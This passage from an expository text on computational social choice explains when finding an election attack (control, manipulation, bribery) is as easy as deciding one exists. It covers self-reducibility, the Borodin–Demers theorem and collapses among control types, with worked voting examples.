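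If the simpler decision version is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can produce the attacks unless P equals NP. Any such algorithm would also solve the decision version, since the answer is yes if it outputs an attack and no if it outputs −1. *Search versus Decision* (2019) compares the decision problem to asking whether there is a needle in a haystack and the search problem to finding it.

### Finding a satisfying assignment from yes-or-no answers

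Less obviously, a fast way to learn whether a solution exists also helps in finding one, for almost all natural problems. In *Computational Social Choice and Computational Complexity* (2017), Lane Hemaspaandra gives this as the reason complexity theory concentrates on decision problems.

Satisfiability is the standard example. A formula is satisfiable exactly if it remains satisfiable after one sets its first variable to true, or after one sets it to false. Somebody with a SAT oracle can therefore fix the variables one at a time. Take the earlier formula

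(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z).

| Question to the oracle | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formula satisfiable? | Yes | A satisfying assignment exists |
| Is it still satisfiable with x false? | Yes | Set x to false |
| Is it still satisfiable with x and y false? | No | Set y to true |
| Is it still satisfiable with x false, y true and z false? | No | Set z to true |

If the answer is "no", the other value must work, because the formula was satisfiable before that step, so there is no need for a second question about the same variable. A formula with n variables therefore takes n + 1 questions. With 60 variables, that is 61 questions, compared with more than a billion billion possible assignments.

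Self-reducibility makes this work. A problem is self-reducible if one can answer a question about an instance by asking the same question about smaller instances. Hemaspaandra (2019), in *The Power of Self-Reducibility*, traces the idea to work by Schnorr and by Meyer and Paterson in the 1970s. Hadzilacos uses the term more broadly, calling a problem self-reducible if its search or optimisation version reduces to its decision version. Every NP-complete problem is self-reducible in that sense. *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* uses "downward self-reducible" for the narrower property, in which all questions must concern smaller instances, and states that many natural NP-complete problems have it.

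When the decision version of an attack problem is NP-complete, finding an attack therefore takes at most polynomially more work than deciding whether one exists. Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985), in *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?*, answered yes for ordinary sequential computation. They were less sure about fast parallel computation, because each question in a procedure like the one above depends on the previous answer.

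For problems in NP that are not NP-complete, deciding whether a solution exists and finding one may not be equivalent. A polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether a whole number is the product of two smaller ones, but nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the factors on an ordinary computer, and much of cryptography relies on there being none. In *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1991) constructed a problem in NP for which search does not reduce to decision, assuming that deterministic and nondeterministic double exponential time differ. So a proof is needed to show that finding a successful attack on an election reduces to deciding whether one exists, as it does for SAT.

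### Finding the voters to delete

Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton went through the standard attacks one by one. Their procedure for control by deleting voters closely resembles the one for SAT. The chair has an oracle for the decision version and proceeds as follows:

1. Ask whether p can win after at most k deletions. If not, report that no attack exists.
2. Go through the voters one at a time. For each voter, ask whether p can win if the chair deletes that voter and at most k − 1 others. If so, delete the voter and lower k by one. If not, keep the voter.
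3. Stop when k reaches 0 or every voter has had a turn.

Suppose the chair has a limit of 2 and wants b to be the sole plurality winner of the nine-voter election. The chair happens to start with a c-voter, then moves to a b-voter, and then to the a-voters.

| Proposed deletion | Votes left | Deletions still allowed | Can b win? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | a 4, b 3, c 2 | 2 | Yes | Start the search |
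| A c-voter | a 4, b 3, c 1 | 1 | No | Keep |
| A b-voter | a 4, b 2, c 2 | 1 | No | Keep |
| An a-voter | a 3, b 3, c 2 | 1 | Yes | Delete |
| Another a-voter | a 2, b 3, c 2 | 0 | Yes | Delete and stop |

The oracle gave its last yes with no deletions left, so b wins the remaining election as it stands. If the chair had gone through all the voters with some deletions unused, b would also be winning, because the oracle would have confirmed that an attack was still possible and the chair would have ruled out deleting any of the remaining voters.

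The procedure takes at most one question per voter, plus the initial one. With 1,000 voters and a limit of 100, that is at most 1,001 questions, even though there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 voters. The attack it finds is within the limit but may not be the smallest.

This procedure works for any voting rule, however hard its winners are to compute, because the chair never has to count the votes. Under some rules, such as Lewis Carroll's, even finding the winner is NP-hard, so a chair might be unable to check directly whether a proposed deletion worked, whereas anyone can check a SAT assignment by plugging it into the formula. The chair can instead find out who wins by using the oracle for control by deleting voters, because the decision version with a limit of 0 deletions is the winner problem.

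The result also holds when the input gives each distinct ranking with the number of voters who hold it, instead of listing every ballot. Asking about voters one at a time could then take too long, because a few digits can represent millions of people, so Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton use binary search to find how many voters with each ranking to delete.

### The fourteen control problems

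Similar procedures work for other control problems. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton proved that, under every voting rule, search reduces to decision for these fourteen:

| Group | Control problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Adding voters and deleting voters, each constructive and destructive | 4 |
| Candidates | Adding candidates with a limit, adding candidates without a limit, and deleting candidates, each constructive and destructive | 6 |
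| Partition | Partition of candidates and run-off partition of candidates, each with ties promoting and with ties eliminating, destructive only | 4 |

The theorem is stated for the co-winner model. As the example shows, the procedure for deleting voters also works in the unique-winner model if the oracle uses that model too.

To choose which voters to add, the chair moves one person at a time from the pool into the electorate and asks whether p can still win with at most k − 1 further additions. If not, the chair leaves that person out permanently. The same method works for adding candidates. When there is no limit on the number of additions, the chair has to go through the whole pool, because there is no k that can reach 0 and end the search.

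In the four partition problems, the chair instead keeps removing candidates other than p while an attack remains possible, then holds a first round among the rest. The chair cannot count the votes, but it knows that the attack works with these candidates because, according to the oracle, an attack is possible with them but not after any further removal.

For all fourteen problems, if a fast algorithm can tell whether an attack exists, another fast algorithm can find one. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton showed that, under a widely believed assumption, this can fail for each of the other twelve attacks they studied, including manipulation and bribery.

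### A greedy algorithm for a single manipulator

Manipulation has no such guarantee for every rule, but the attack is often easy to find under particular rules. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton observe that nearly all papers that prove an attack easy to recognise do so by giving an algorithm that produces the attack. An early example is the greedy algorithm of Bartholdi and colleagues, which fills the manipulator's ballot from the top down without letting any other candidate overtake p. They asked only whether some ballot would make p win, but their algorithm also solves the search version, because it outputs such a ballot or reports that none exists.

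Procaccia (2021) works through an example in *Strategic Manipulation* that uses Borda with four candidates. Two voters have already ranked *b* first, followed by *a*, *c* and *d*, and a third voter wants *a* to be the sole winner. Before the third voter's ballot, *b* has 6 points, *a* has 4, *c* has 2 and *d* has 0.

| Place on the third ballot | Points | Candidates who do not fit | Choice | New score |
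|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | – | a | 7 |
| Second | 2 | b, who would reach 8 | c | 4 |
| Third | 1 | b, who would tie with a on 7 | d | 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | – | b | 6 |

The ballot a > c > d > b makes a win by 7 points to 6. In the co-winner model, ranking b third would also work, because a tie is enough.

The algorithm can also show that no ballot works. In the nine-voter election, the Borda scores are b 12, a 8 and c 7. Suppose a tenth voter wants a to win. The algorithm puts a first, which raises a to 10 points, and can put c second because c then has only 8. But b beats a with 12 points even in last place, so the algorithm reports failure.

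Borda allows the manipulator to choose one place at a time because it meets two conditions. Bartholdi and colleagues hold the other voters' ballots fixed and write S(P, i) for the score of candidate i when the manipulator casts ballot P. They require S to be:

- **Responsive:** a candidate with the highest score wins.
- **Monotone:** if everyone below candidate i on ballot P is also below i on ballot Q, then S(P, i) is at most S(Q, i).

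Monotonicity says that a candidate's score cannot fall when the manipulator ranks that candidate above additional rivals.

To see why these conditions suffice, suppose that the algorithm gets stuck even though some ballot G would make p win. Let u be the candidate whom G ranks highest among those the algorithm has not yet placed. Let H be the ballot that results from putting u in the next place and the other unplaced candidates below u in any order. Then

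S(H, p) ≥ S(G, p) ≥ S(G, u) ≥ S(H, u).

The first inequality holds because H puts p at the top. The middle one holds because p wins with G. The last one holds because only the other unplaced candidates are below u on H, and G also puts all of them below u. So u does not overtake p when the manipulator casts H, and the algorithm could have put u in the next place. This contradicts the assumption that the algorithm was stuck.

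With m candidates, the algorithm computes at most about m² scores, so it runs in polynomial time whenever the scores are easy to compute. The conditions cover maximin as well as plurality, Borda and Copeland. Maximin scores each candidate by the number of supporters they have in their worst head-to-head contest. The conditions also cover mixtures of these rules, such as a "baroque" rule from Bartholdi and colleagues that adds a third of the Borda score, a fifth of the Copeland score and two sevenths of the maximin score. Such a rule might confuse voters, but a computer could still quickly work out how to manipulate it.

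### Certifiable vulnerability

For control, *Anyone but Him*, by Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, defines a vulnerable rule as certifiably vulnerable if a polynomial-time algorithm can both decide whether an attack can succeed and, if so, produce the chair's best action. For adding and deleting, the best action is the one that adds or deletes the fewest candidates or voters. For partition, any successful split is enough.

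The distinction is easy to miss. In their introduction, they describe a system as vulnerable in the 1992 sense if a fast algorithm can tell the chair how to succeed. They add in a footnote that this is closer to certifiable vulnerability, because the 1992 definition requires only deciding whether the chair can succeed.

Each time they prove plurality, Condorcet or approval voting vulnerable, they also prove it certifiably vulnerable. They note that the same holds for the older results they cite, sometimes after a change to the algorithm. Under Condorcet's rule, for example, the list of rivals whom p fails to beat settles the decision problem for deleting candidates, and it is also the smallest set whose deletion makes p win.

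Finding the smallest successful attack can be much harder than finding any successful attack. Under Llull's rule, for example, constructive control by adding candidates is easy without a limit on how many are added but NP-hard with one. A chair with no limit can quickly find some successful group of newcomers. But a fast way to find the smallest successful group would also solve the version with a limit, because the chair could compare that group's size with the limit k. Llull's rule is therefore vulnerable to adding candidates without a limit but, unless P equals NP, not certifiably vulnerable in the original sense.

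This gap cannot arise for the eight adding and deleting problems that have a limit. The chair can ask the oracle about limits of 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer is yes, then search for an attack within that limit, which will be as small as possible. Later papers generally use a weaker definition of "certifiably" than the original, requiring only that a fast algorithm produce some successful attack, whatever its size.

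### When the decision version can mislead

Studying the decision version instead of the search version can mislead only when the decision version is easy. If the decision version is NP-hard, finding an attack is NP-hard too. If it is easy, an efficient way to find an attack is sure to exist for the fourteen control problems. For manipulation, bribery and the remaining kinds of partition, one has to check whether the proof that the decision version is easy also shows how to find an attack efficiently.

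## Attacks that can be recognised but not found

For manipulation, bribery and eight kinds of control by partition, a fast way to tell whether an attack exists may give no fast way to find one. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved this in *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems*, which appeared as a preprint in 2012, at a conference in 2013 and in a journal in 2020. The proof rests on the assumption that P differs from NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems that are in both NP and coNP. If so, then for each of twelve attacks there is a voting rule with three properties:

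1. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute the winners.
2. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the attack can succeed.
3. No polynomial-time algorithm can find a successful attack in every case where one exists.

The table marks these twelve attacks with "gap".

| Attack | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Gap | Gap |
| Bribery | Gap | Gap |
| Partition of voters, ties promote | Gap | Gap |
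| Partition of voters, ties eliminate | Gap | Gap |
| Partition of candidates, ties promote | Gap | No gap |
| Partition of candidates, ties eliminate | Gap | No gap |
| Run-off partition of candidates, ties promote | Gap | No gap |
| Run-off partition of candidates, ties eliminate | Gap | No gap |

The four entries marked "no gap" are among the fourteen control problems for which search reduces to decision under every voting rule. If the assumption holds, no such reduction can work under every rule for the other twelve, because it would turn a fast decision algorithm into a fast search algorithm. The first property rules out the less interesting explanation that attacks are hard to find only because the winner is hard to determine.

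### Certificates for both answers

A problem in NP ∩ coNP has short certificates for both yes and no answers. Every problem in P is in this class, but it is not known whether the class contains any others.

Factoring suggests that it does. One can ask whether a whole number n has a factor between 2 and k. For n = 91, the answer is yes if k is 10 and no if k is 5. The prime factorisation 91 = 7 × 13 proves both answers, since anyone can multiply 7 by 13, check that both are prime and see that 7 is the smaller. The same check works for a thousand-digit number once somebody has its factorisation.

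If P equalled NP ∩ coNP, a polynomial-time algorithm could answer this question without a certificate. One could then find the smallest prime factor of a thousand-digit number in about 3,300 questions by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. RSA encryption depends on factoring being hard, so it would no longer be secure. According to Lane Hemaspaandra, either the foundations of cryptography are deeply flawed, or the standard definitions classify some attacks as tractable although no efficient algorithm can find them.

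The assumption that P ≠ NP ∩ coNP is stronger than P ≠ NP, which is all that most hardness results in this field need. P might equal NP ∩ coNP even if P ≠ NP. At least one well-known problem in NP ∩ coNP has also turned out to be easy. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate, which put primality testing in the class, and in 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Factoring is one candidate for a hard problem in the class, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues also list problems about lattices and stochastic games. A fast factoring algorithm would therefore weaken the case for the assumption without refuting it.

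### Formulas that are obviously satisfiable

The link from NP ∩ coNP to elections is a theorem that Allan Borodin and Alan Demers essentially proved in a technical report of 1976. If P differs from NP ∩ coNP, then there is a set B of logical formulas such that:

1. A polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether a formula is in B.
2. Every formula in B is satisfiable.
3. No polynomial-time algorithm can find a satisfying assignment for every formula in B.

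To build such a set, start with a problem that is in NP ∩ coNP but not in P. Cook's proof that SAT is NP-complete gives a fast method for turning the question "does this instance have a valid certificate?" into a formula. For each instance i, the method produces a formula Yes(i), which is satisfiable exactly when i has a certificate for yes, and a formula No(i), which is satisfiable exactly when i has a certificate for no. Hemaspaandra and Narváez (2016), in *The Opacity of Backbones*, join the two with an extra variable, here called s:

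(s and Yes(i)) or (not s and No(i)).

Yes(i) and No(i) share no variables, and s appears in neither. The set B contains one such formula for every instance i.

Every formula in B is satisfiable, because every instance has either a yes-certificate or a no-certificate. No instance has both, so s is true in every satisfying assignment if the answer is yes, and false in every one if the answer is no. An algorithm that finds satisfying assignments therefore also solves the original problem, which is not in P. A fast algorithm can recognise the formulas in B if they are built with Zvi Galil's version of Cook's method, which makes it possible to recover i from the finished formula. To test a formula, the algorithm recovers i, builds the formula for i and checks that the two match.

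If the hard problem is factoring, i might be a thousand-digit number together with a limit k. Anybody can write down the formula for i and be certain that it is satisfiable, but finding the value of s means finding out whether the number has a factor up to k.

The procedure from the previous section, which fixes one variable at a time, doesn't work here because it needs an oracle for SAT, and an algorithm that recognises B is much weaker. Setting s to true leaves essentially Yes(i), which does not have the form of a formula in B. The algorithm for B therefore rejects it whether or not it is satisfiable, and the procedure fails at the first variable.

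*Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter argument that needs no formulas. Its example is the set of all strings, for which the answer to the decision problem is always yes. If an empty certificate is enough, the search problem is trivial. If a string's certificate has to prove that the string is or is not in some hard set in NP ∩ coNP, no fast algorithm can find the certificates. The decision problem is the same in both cases, so the difference in difficulty comes entirely from what counts as a solution.

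The 1976 report never became a conference or journal paper, and nobody applied the theorem outside complexity theory for 36 years, until it was used to study elections. Lane Hemaspaandra attributes this neglect to the theorem's concerning only a somewhat pathological subset of SAT. Hemaspaandra and Narváez later applied it to the study of SAT solvers, the programs that look for satisfying assignments. A solver can save work if it knows which variables have the same value in every satisfying assignment. In the formula above, s is clearly such a variable, but finding its value is hard.

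### A voting rule built around a puzzle

To prove the theorem for manipulation, Hemaspaandra and colleagues designed a voting rule under which a ballot counts only if it contains a solution to a formula in B. Candidates' names are strings of 0s and 1s, and the rule works as follows:

1. Sort the candidates by name, in dictionary order, and write down the last digit of each name. The resulting string is the code of a formula.
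2. Give the sorted candidates the digits 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Read each ballot from the bottom up, replacing candidates with their digits. With m candidates, stop after m/2 − 1 places (rounding m/2 down if m is odd). The resulting string is an assignment, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
3. If the formula is not in B, nobody wins. If it is, a candidate wins when at least one voter ranks that candidate first on a ballot whose assignment satisfies the formula.

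Here is a small example with eight candidates, labelled a to h in the order of their names.

| Candidate | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0001 | 0010 | 0101 | 0111 | 1000 | 1010 | 1101 | 1110 |
| Last digit, for the formula | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit on ballots, for the assignment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The names spell 10110010. Real codes are much longer, but suppose that this one stands for the formula used earlier,

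(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z),

and that the formula is in B. With eight candidates, the last three places on a ballot give the values of x, y and z.

Suppose there is only one voter, a manipulator who wants a to win. The ballot

a > d > f > g > h > e > c > b

ends, from the bottom up, with b, c and e. Their digits are 0, 1 and 1, so x is false and y and z are true. This satisfies the formula, and a wins. If the voter swaps the last two candidates, the digits become 1, 0 and 1. Now x is true and y is false, the second clause fails, and nobody wins.

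The greedy algorithm from the previous section is useless here, because the order of the candidates below the favourite decides whether the favourite wins.

The three properties are now easy to check.

Computing the winners takes polynomial time. A computer reads the formula off the names, tests whether it is in B, and checks one assignment for each ballot.

**Deciding whether manipulation can succeed is easy.** If the formula is not in B, the answer is no. If it is in B and there is at least one manipulator, the answer is yes for every candidate p, because a satisfying assignment exists and a manipulator can put it at the bottom of a ballot with p at the top. There are always enough candidates to do this. In the example, four candidates have the digit 1 and four have the digit 0, so at least three of each remain after p takes first place, and the assignment needs only three digits. If there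 are no manipulators, the algorithm computes the winners.

**Finding the ballot is hard.** Suppose a fast algorithm could always find a winning ballot. Given any formula in B, we could name the candidates so that their names spell out its code, as in the table, where each name is a position number followed by one digit of the code. If we ran the algorithm on an election with these candidates and a single manipulator, the bottom of the ballot it returned would be a satisfying assignment. We could therefore quickly find a satisfying assignment for every formula in B, which the Borodin–Demers theorem rules out.

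A manipulator can know that every candidate would be elected by some ballot without being able to find any of these ballots. This can happen even when the manipulator is the only voter. Other voters may make the task easier, since the manipulator could copy the solution from any ballot that already contains one.

### Bribery and partition

The same rule works for constructive bribery. The election has one voter, the limit is one bribe, and the briber has to write a ballot that contains a solution. For destructive manipulation and bribery, Hemaspaandra and colleagues changed who wins under the rule. If the formula is in B, everybody wins unless some ballot contains a solution, in which case nobody wins. An attacker who wants to stop p from winning therefore has to find a solution.

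Control by partition needs other rules, because the chair cannot write ballots. The only thing the chair chooses is the split, so the split has to contain the solution. For run-off partition of candidates, the rule ignores the votes altogether. There are two main candidates, p and q, whose names contain the formula, and two further candidates for each variable, one standing for "true" and one for "false". Somebody wins in only three situations:

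- If p stands with exactly one candidate for each variable, and these spell a satisfying assignment, p wins.
- If q stands with exactly one candidate for each variable, q wins, whatever the assignment.
- If p and q stand alone, p wins.

For the example formula, the chair can put p in one part with the candidates for "x false", "y true" and "z true", and q in the other with the remaining three. Both p and q win their first rounds, and p wins the final. Any successful split gives a satisfying assignment in the same way.

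Without candidate q, the decision problem could become hard. An algorithm has to give the right answer for every input, including one in which the candidate for "y true" is missing. If p could win such an election without q, the algorithm would have to decide whether the formula has a satisfying assignment in which y is false. Knowing that the formula is satisfiable does not answer that question. With q, p can win only if both parts contain exactly one candidate for each variable, so both candidates for every variable must be present. The chair can then form any assignment, including one that satisfies the formula. The decision algorithm therefore only has to check that the list of candidates is complete.

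For partition of voters, the first choices of the voters in a district encode an assignment, and p has to win both districts. The hard instances have two voters for each variable, one for each value, so when one district has a satisfying assignment, the other has its reverse, with every value flipped. The rule therefore makes p win a district with either a satisfying assignment or the reverse of one. It always elects exactly one candidate, so the ties-promote and ties-eliminate models give the same result. The same rule also covers the destructive versions, for four cases in all.

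Partition of candidates was the hardest to handle, because some candidates skip the first round and the voting rule cannot depend on whether a given election is the first round or the final. Hemaspaandra and colleagues needed two rules, one for each way of handling ties.

### Why the twelve cases stand or fall together

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that each gap exists if and only if there is a set B with the three properties in the Borodin–Demers theorem. Either all twelve gaps exist or none does, therefore, even though the rules have little in common. The constructions above prove the "if" direction.

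To see why a single gap produces such a set, suppose that some voting rule has a gap for bribery. Cook's method turns each instance in which the briber can succeed into a formula whose satisfying assignments describe successful bribes. It applies because the winners are easy to compute, so one can quickly check whether a proposed bribe works. The formulas are all satisfiable, and one can easily recognise them by recovering the instance from the formula and running the fast decision algorithm on it. But no fast algorithm can find satisfying assignments for all of them, because such an algorithm would also find the bribes. The formulas therefore form a set like B, from which one can construct rules with the other eleven gaps.

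This equivalence holds whether or not P differs from NP ∩ coNP. If P equals NP, there are no gaps, because finding a certificate is then always easy. The case in which P differs from NP but equals NP ∩ coNP was still open when the paper appeared, and a set like B might exist even then. Russell Impagliazzo and Moni Naor had shown in 1988 that this happens relative to a certain oracle, but their result doesn't settle the question for computation without one.

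### How often the search fails

The third property means only that every fast search algorithm fails on some instances. There must be infinitely many of these, since a programmer could fix a finite number by storing the right answers, but they might still be extremely rare. Hemaspaandra and Narváez consider a sceptic's objection that an algorithm might make one mistake and then be right on the next 2^(2^(2^(2^n))) inputs, where n is the length of the input it got wrong.

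Hemaspaandra and colleagues answered this worry with a theorem that relates how often the search fails to how often algorithms fail on problems in NP ∩ coNP. Let f be any function that never decreases. Suppose that NP ∩ coNP contains a problem on which every polynomial-time algorithm gives the wrong answer for at least f(n) instances of length up to n, for infinitely many n. Then for each of the twelve attacks there are a number ε > 0 and a voting rule such that:

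- computing the winners and deciding whether the attack can succeed are both easy;
- every polynomial-time search algorithm fails on at least f(n^ε) instances of length up to n, for infinitely many n.

A second version of the theorem replaces "infinitely many n" with "all but finitely many n" in both places.

The proof uses one-to-one reductions, which never turn two different instances into the same one. An ordinary reduction could turn a thousand hard instances into a single hard election, cutting the number of failures from a thousand to one. Here each instance of the original problem gives a different formula, and each formula gives a different election, so a thousand hard instances give a thousand hard elections. According to Lane Hemaspaandra, complexity theorists used one-to-one reductions heavily in the 1970s to try to show that all NP-complete problems are essentially the same problem,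 but now seldom discuss them.

The number ε appears because the elections are longer than the instances they come from. Suppose that instances of length n become elections of length n³, and that every algorithm for the original problem fails on at least 2^(n/2) instances of length up to n. Elections of length 1,000,000 then correspond to instances of length 100, so the theorem guarantees 2⁵⁰ failures, or about a million billion, but the number of possible inputs of this length has about 300,000 digits. The theorem is therefore a reply to the sceptic, but it does not show that the search fails on more than a tiny fraction of inputs. Hemaspaandra and Narváez, who proved a similar result, defend this kind of loss as normal for polynomial-time reductions but admit that a constant in an exponent can greatly change the actual numbers. The theorem also does not apply to ordinary voting rules, for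 which the frequency of hard cases is a separate question.

### Are the rules too artificial?

The puzzle rule is unsuitable for real elections. A thousand voters could all rank a first and still elect nobody because none of them had solved the formula. Changing a candidate's name would also change the formula, which might then no longer be in B. The rule is anonymous, because it does not matter which voter cast which ballot, but it is not neutral, because the result can depend on the candidates' names.

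Lane Hemaspaandra concedes that the voting rules are "likely not very natural" but replies that the attacks are natural. Manipulation, bribery and control by partition had standard definitions long before anyone asked whether attacks could be easy to recognise but hard to find, and nobody adjusted the definitions to produce that gap. This is a fair defence of the theorem as a result about definitions, because the standard definitions apply to any voting rule, and one strange rule is enough to show that an easy decision problem does not guarantee an easy search problem. The theorem is a much weaker warning about elections that people actually hold, because all the rules in the proof are invented, and proofs that the decision problem is easy for familiar rules nearly always show how to find the attack too.

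The dependence on names is less of a problem than it may seem. Carleton and colleagues also allow rules that depend on names, and they point out that this strengthens their results. Their main results hold for every voting rule, so allowing more rules means proving more. But allowing more rules makes it easier to prove that at least one rule has a gap.

For manipulation, however, a neutral rule can have a gap if the ballots encode the formula instead of the candidates' names. Under one such rule, nobody wins unless there are exactly six ballots, of which three are identical, two others are identical, and the last is different from both. The ranking that appears three times replaces the dictionary order of the names. Relative to that order, the ranking that appears twice encodes the formula, and the remaining ballot encodes an assignment. If the formula is in B and the assignment satisfies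 it, the top choice on that last ballot wins. The rule is neutral because it doesn't depend on the candidates' names. If the first five ballots are already fixed, a manipulator who casts the sixth still has to find an assignment that satisfies the formula.

Larger coalitions might also control the order or the formula, which could make the decision problem harder. The problem stays easy if B also includes some formulas that every assignment satisfies, because such a coalition can then choose one of them. The resulting rule is neutral and anonymous but no more sensible than the original, so neutrality and anonymity together do not exclude artificial examples.

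A more natural voting rule might also have a gap between recognising that an attack exists and finding it. Factoring seems to have such a gap, because every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factorisation but finding it appears to be hard. A similar voting rule would need a proof that an attack exists which gives no efficient way to construct it. Hemaspaandra and colleagues conclude that researchers should pay more attention to the search versions of problems when defining them.

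## Control types that turned out to be the same problem

A control type is the set of its yes-instances, so two types with different descriptions can be the same set, in which case researchers say the types collapse. If at least one instance belongs to only one of the sets, the types separate. For twenty years after the 1992 paper, researchers treated the standard control types as different problems. In 2012, while studying for which types search reduces to decision, Hemaspaandra and colleagues noticed that some of them were identical.

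A comparison makes sense only if the two types take the same input. Deleting voters requires a limit k and partition does not, so nobody compares them. The 44 standard types fall into five groups:

| Control actions | Input besides the election and p | Types | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates without a limit | A pool of candidates | 4 | 6 |
| Adding candidates with a limit | A pool of candidates and k | 4 | 6 |
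| Adding voters | A pool of voters and k | 4 | 6 |
| Deleting candidates, deleting voters | k | 8 | 28 |
| All forms of partition | Nothing | 24 | 276 |

This leaves 322 comparable pairs out of 946.

### Two kinds of partition with one condition

Suppose the chair tries to stop p from winning by splitting the candidates into two parts. In a run-off partition, both parts go through a first round, while in a partition of candidates, one part skips it and goes straight to the final. If ties promote and the co-winner model applies, the chair must keep p from being even a joint winner. Under every voting rule, either attack can then succeed exactly when p has a *losing set*, which is a set of candidates that includes p and in which p would not win if no one else stood.

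If p has a losing set, meaning a set of candidates that includes p and in which p does not win, the chair makes it one part of the split and holds a first round there. This eliminates p, whether the remaining candidates have a bye or a first round of their own.

Conversely, suppose some split stops p. Then p loses either in a first round or in the final, and the candidates in the contest p lost form a losing set.

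The two types therefore have the same yes-instances. The proof doesn't depend on the form of the ballots, so it also covers approval voting, as Carleton and colleagues pointed out.

In the nine-voter election, a wins under plurality, but the set {a, b} is a losing set for a because b beats a by 5 to 4. The chair can therefore eliminate a by holding a first round between a and b, whatever happens to c. Under Condorcet's rule, b has no losing set because b beats each of the others head to head, so neither kind of partition can prevent b from winning.

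The proof also shows that a chair who can stop p can do so in the first round. A chair who could delete any number of candidates other than p would face the same problem, because deletion also succeeds exactly when p has a losing set.

If ties eliminate, p goes out in the first round unless p is the only winner there. The chair then needs only a set of candidates in which p is not the *sole* winner. The rest of the argument is the same, and the winner model no longer matters. A chair who can only force p into a tie in the final can hold that same contest as a first round, where the tie eliminates p. Four types therefore coincide, which gives six pairs, and the total comes to seven:

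| The attack succeeds if, in some set of candidates that includes p, | Identical control types | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| p is not a winner | DC-PC-TP-NUW, DC-RPC-TP-NUW | 1 |
| p is not the sole winner | DC-PC-TE-NUW, DC-RPC-TE-NUW, DC-PC-TE-UW, DC-RPC-TE-UW | 6 |

(In these codes, PC stands for partition of candidates and RPC for run-off partition of candidates.)

These conditions had already appeared in the 2009 journal version of the paper on Llull and Copeland voting, in a proof that these attacks are easy under Copeland's rule. The paper does not point out that control types with the same condition must be the same type, although two of its authors later helped discover the collapses.

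### Alice, Bob and Carol

The collapse fails in the unique-winner model when ties promote. The chair succeeds if p ties in the final, but a tie in a first round does not eliminate p. A set of candidates in which p only ties is therefore useful only if the chair can get exactly that set into the final, and whether this is possible can depend on byes.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed this with an invented voting rule that ignores the votes:

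- A candidate who stands alone wins.
- If there are two candidates, Alice wins if she is one of them. Otherwise nobody wins.
- If there are three candidates and Alice is one of them, she ties with whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet.
- In all other elections, nobody wins.

Alice, Bob and Carol are standing, and the chair wants to prevent Alice from being the sole winner. In a partition of candidates, the chair can give all three a bye. The final is then the whole election, Alice ties with Bob, and the chair succeeds. In a run-off partition, everybody has to go through a first round:

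| Split | Finalists | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob and Carol / nobody | Alice and Bob | Alice |
| Alice and Bob / Carol | Alice and Carol | Alice |
| Alice and Carol / Bob | Alice and Bob | Alice |
| Alice / Bob and Carol | Alice | Alice |

No split works, so this instance belongs to DC-PC-TP-UW but not to DC-RPC-TP-UW.

A rule that favours somebody called Alice may look like a cheat, but the same thing can happen under plurality with five voters:

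| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | Alice over Bob over Carol |
| 2 | Bob over Alice over Carol |
| 1 | Carol over Alice over Bob |

When all three candidates stand, Alice and Bob tie with two votes each. Head to head, Alice beats Bob by 3 to 2 and Carol by 4 to 1. Giving everybody a bye therefore produces a tie, but every run-off partition ends with Alice beating one opponent in the final. Carleton and colleagues also separated this pair using plurality, so the separation does not require a voting rule that depends on candidates' names.

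Under the ties-eliminate rule, the chair could hold the three-way contest as a first round, and the tie would remove both Alice and Bob. More generally, Carleton and colleagues proved that if either kind of candidate partition can stop p from being the sole winner under the ties-promote rule, then a run-off partition can stop p from winning at all under the ties-eliminate rule.

### No more universal collapses, but some local ones

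Seven overlooked collapses raised the suspicion that there were others. Carleton and colleagues showed that the remaining 315 comparable pairs all separate. A single election is enough to separate a pair, and they found a plurality election that does so for each one.

Some of these elections are tiny, such as one with two candidates, a and b, and a single voter who prefers a to b. Candidate a wins however the chair partitions this election, so it separates all 144 pairs of a constructive and a destructive form of partition. Other pairs needed as many as seven candidates or 18 voters, and for these the researchers used programs that tried random elections until one separated the pair. No run took more than 21 seconds of processor time. Someone else then wrote separate programs to check every example.

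Two control types that differ under plurality may coincide under another voting rule. Carleton and colleagues found one extra collapse for veto, 14 for approval voting and none for plurality, and proved that these three rules have no others.

The extra collapse for veto is that destructive control by partition of voters, with ties eliminating, is the same problem under either winner model. If there are at least three candidates, the chair can always keep p out of the final. The chair picks two rivals, d and e, and puts all the voters who rank e last in one part and everybody else in the other. Nobody in the first part ranks d last, and nobody in the second ranks e last, so p can at best tie with d in the first part and with e in the second. Since ties eliminate, p does not advance from either part.

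In the nine-voter election, b wins under veto because no voter ranks b last. But if the chair separates the four voters who rank c last from the five who rank a last, b ties with a in the first group and with c in the second, so no candidate reaches the final.

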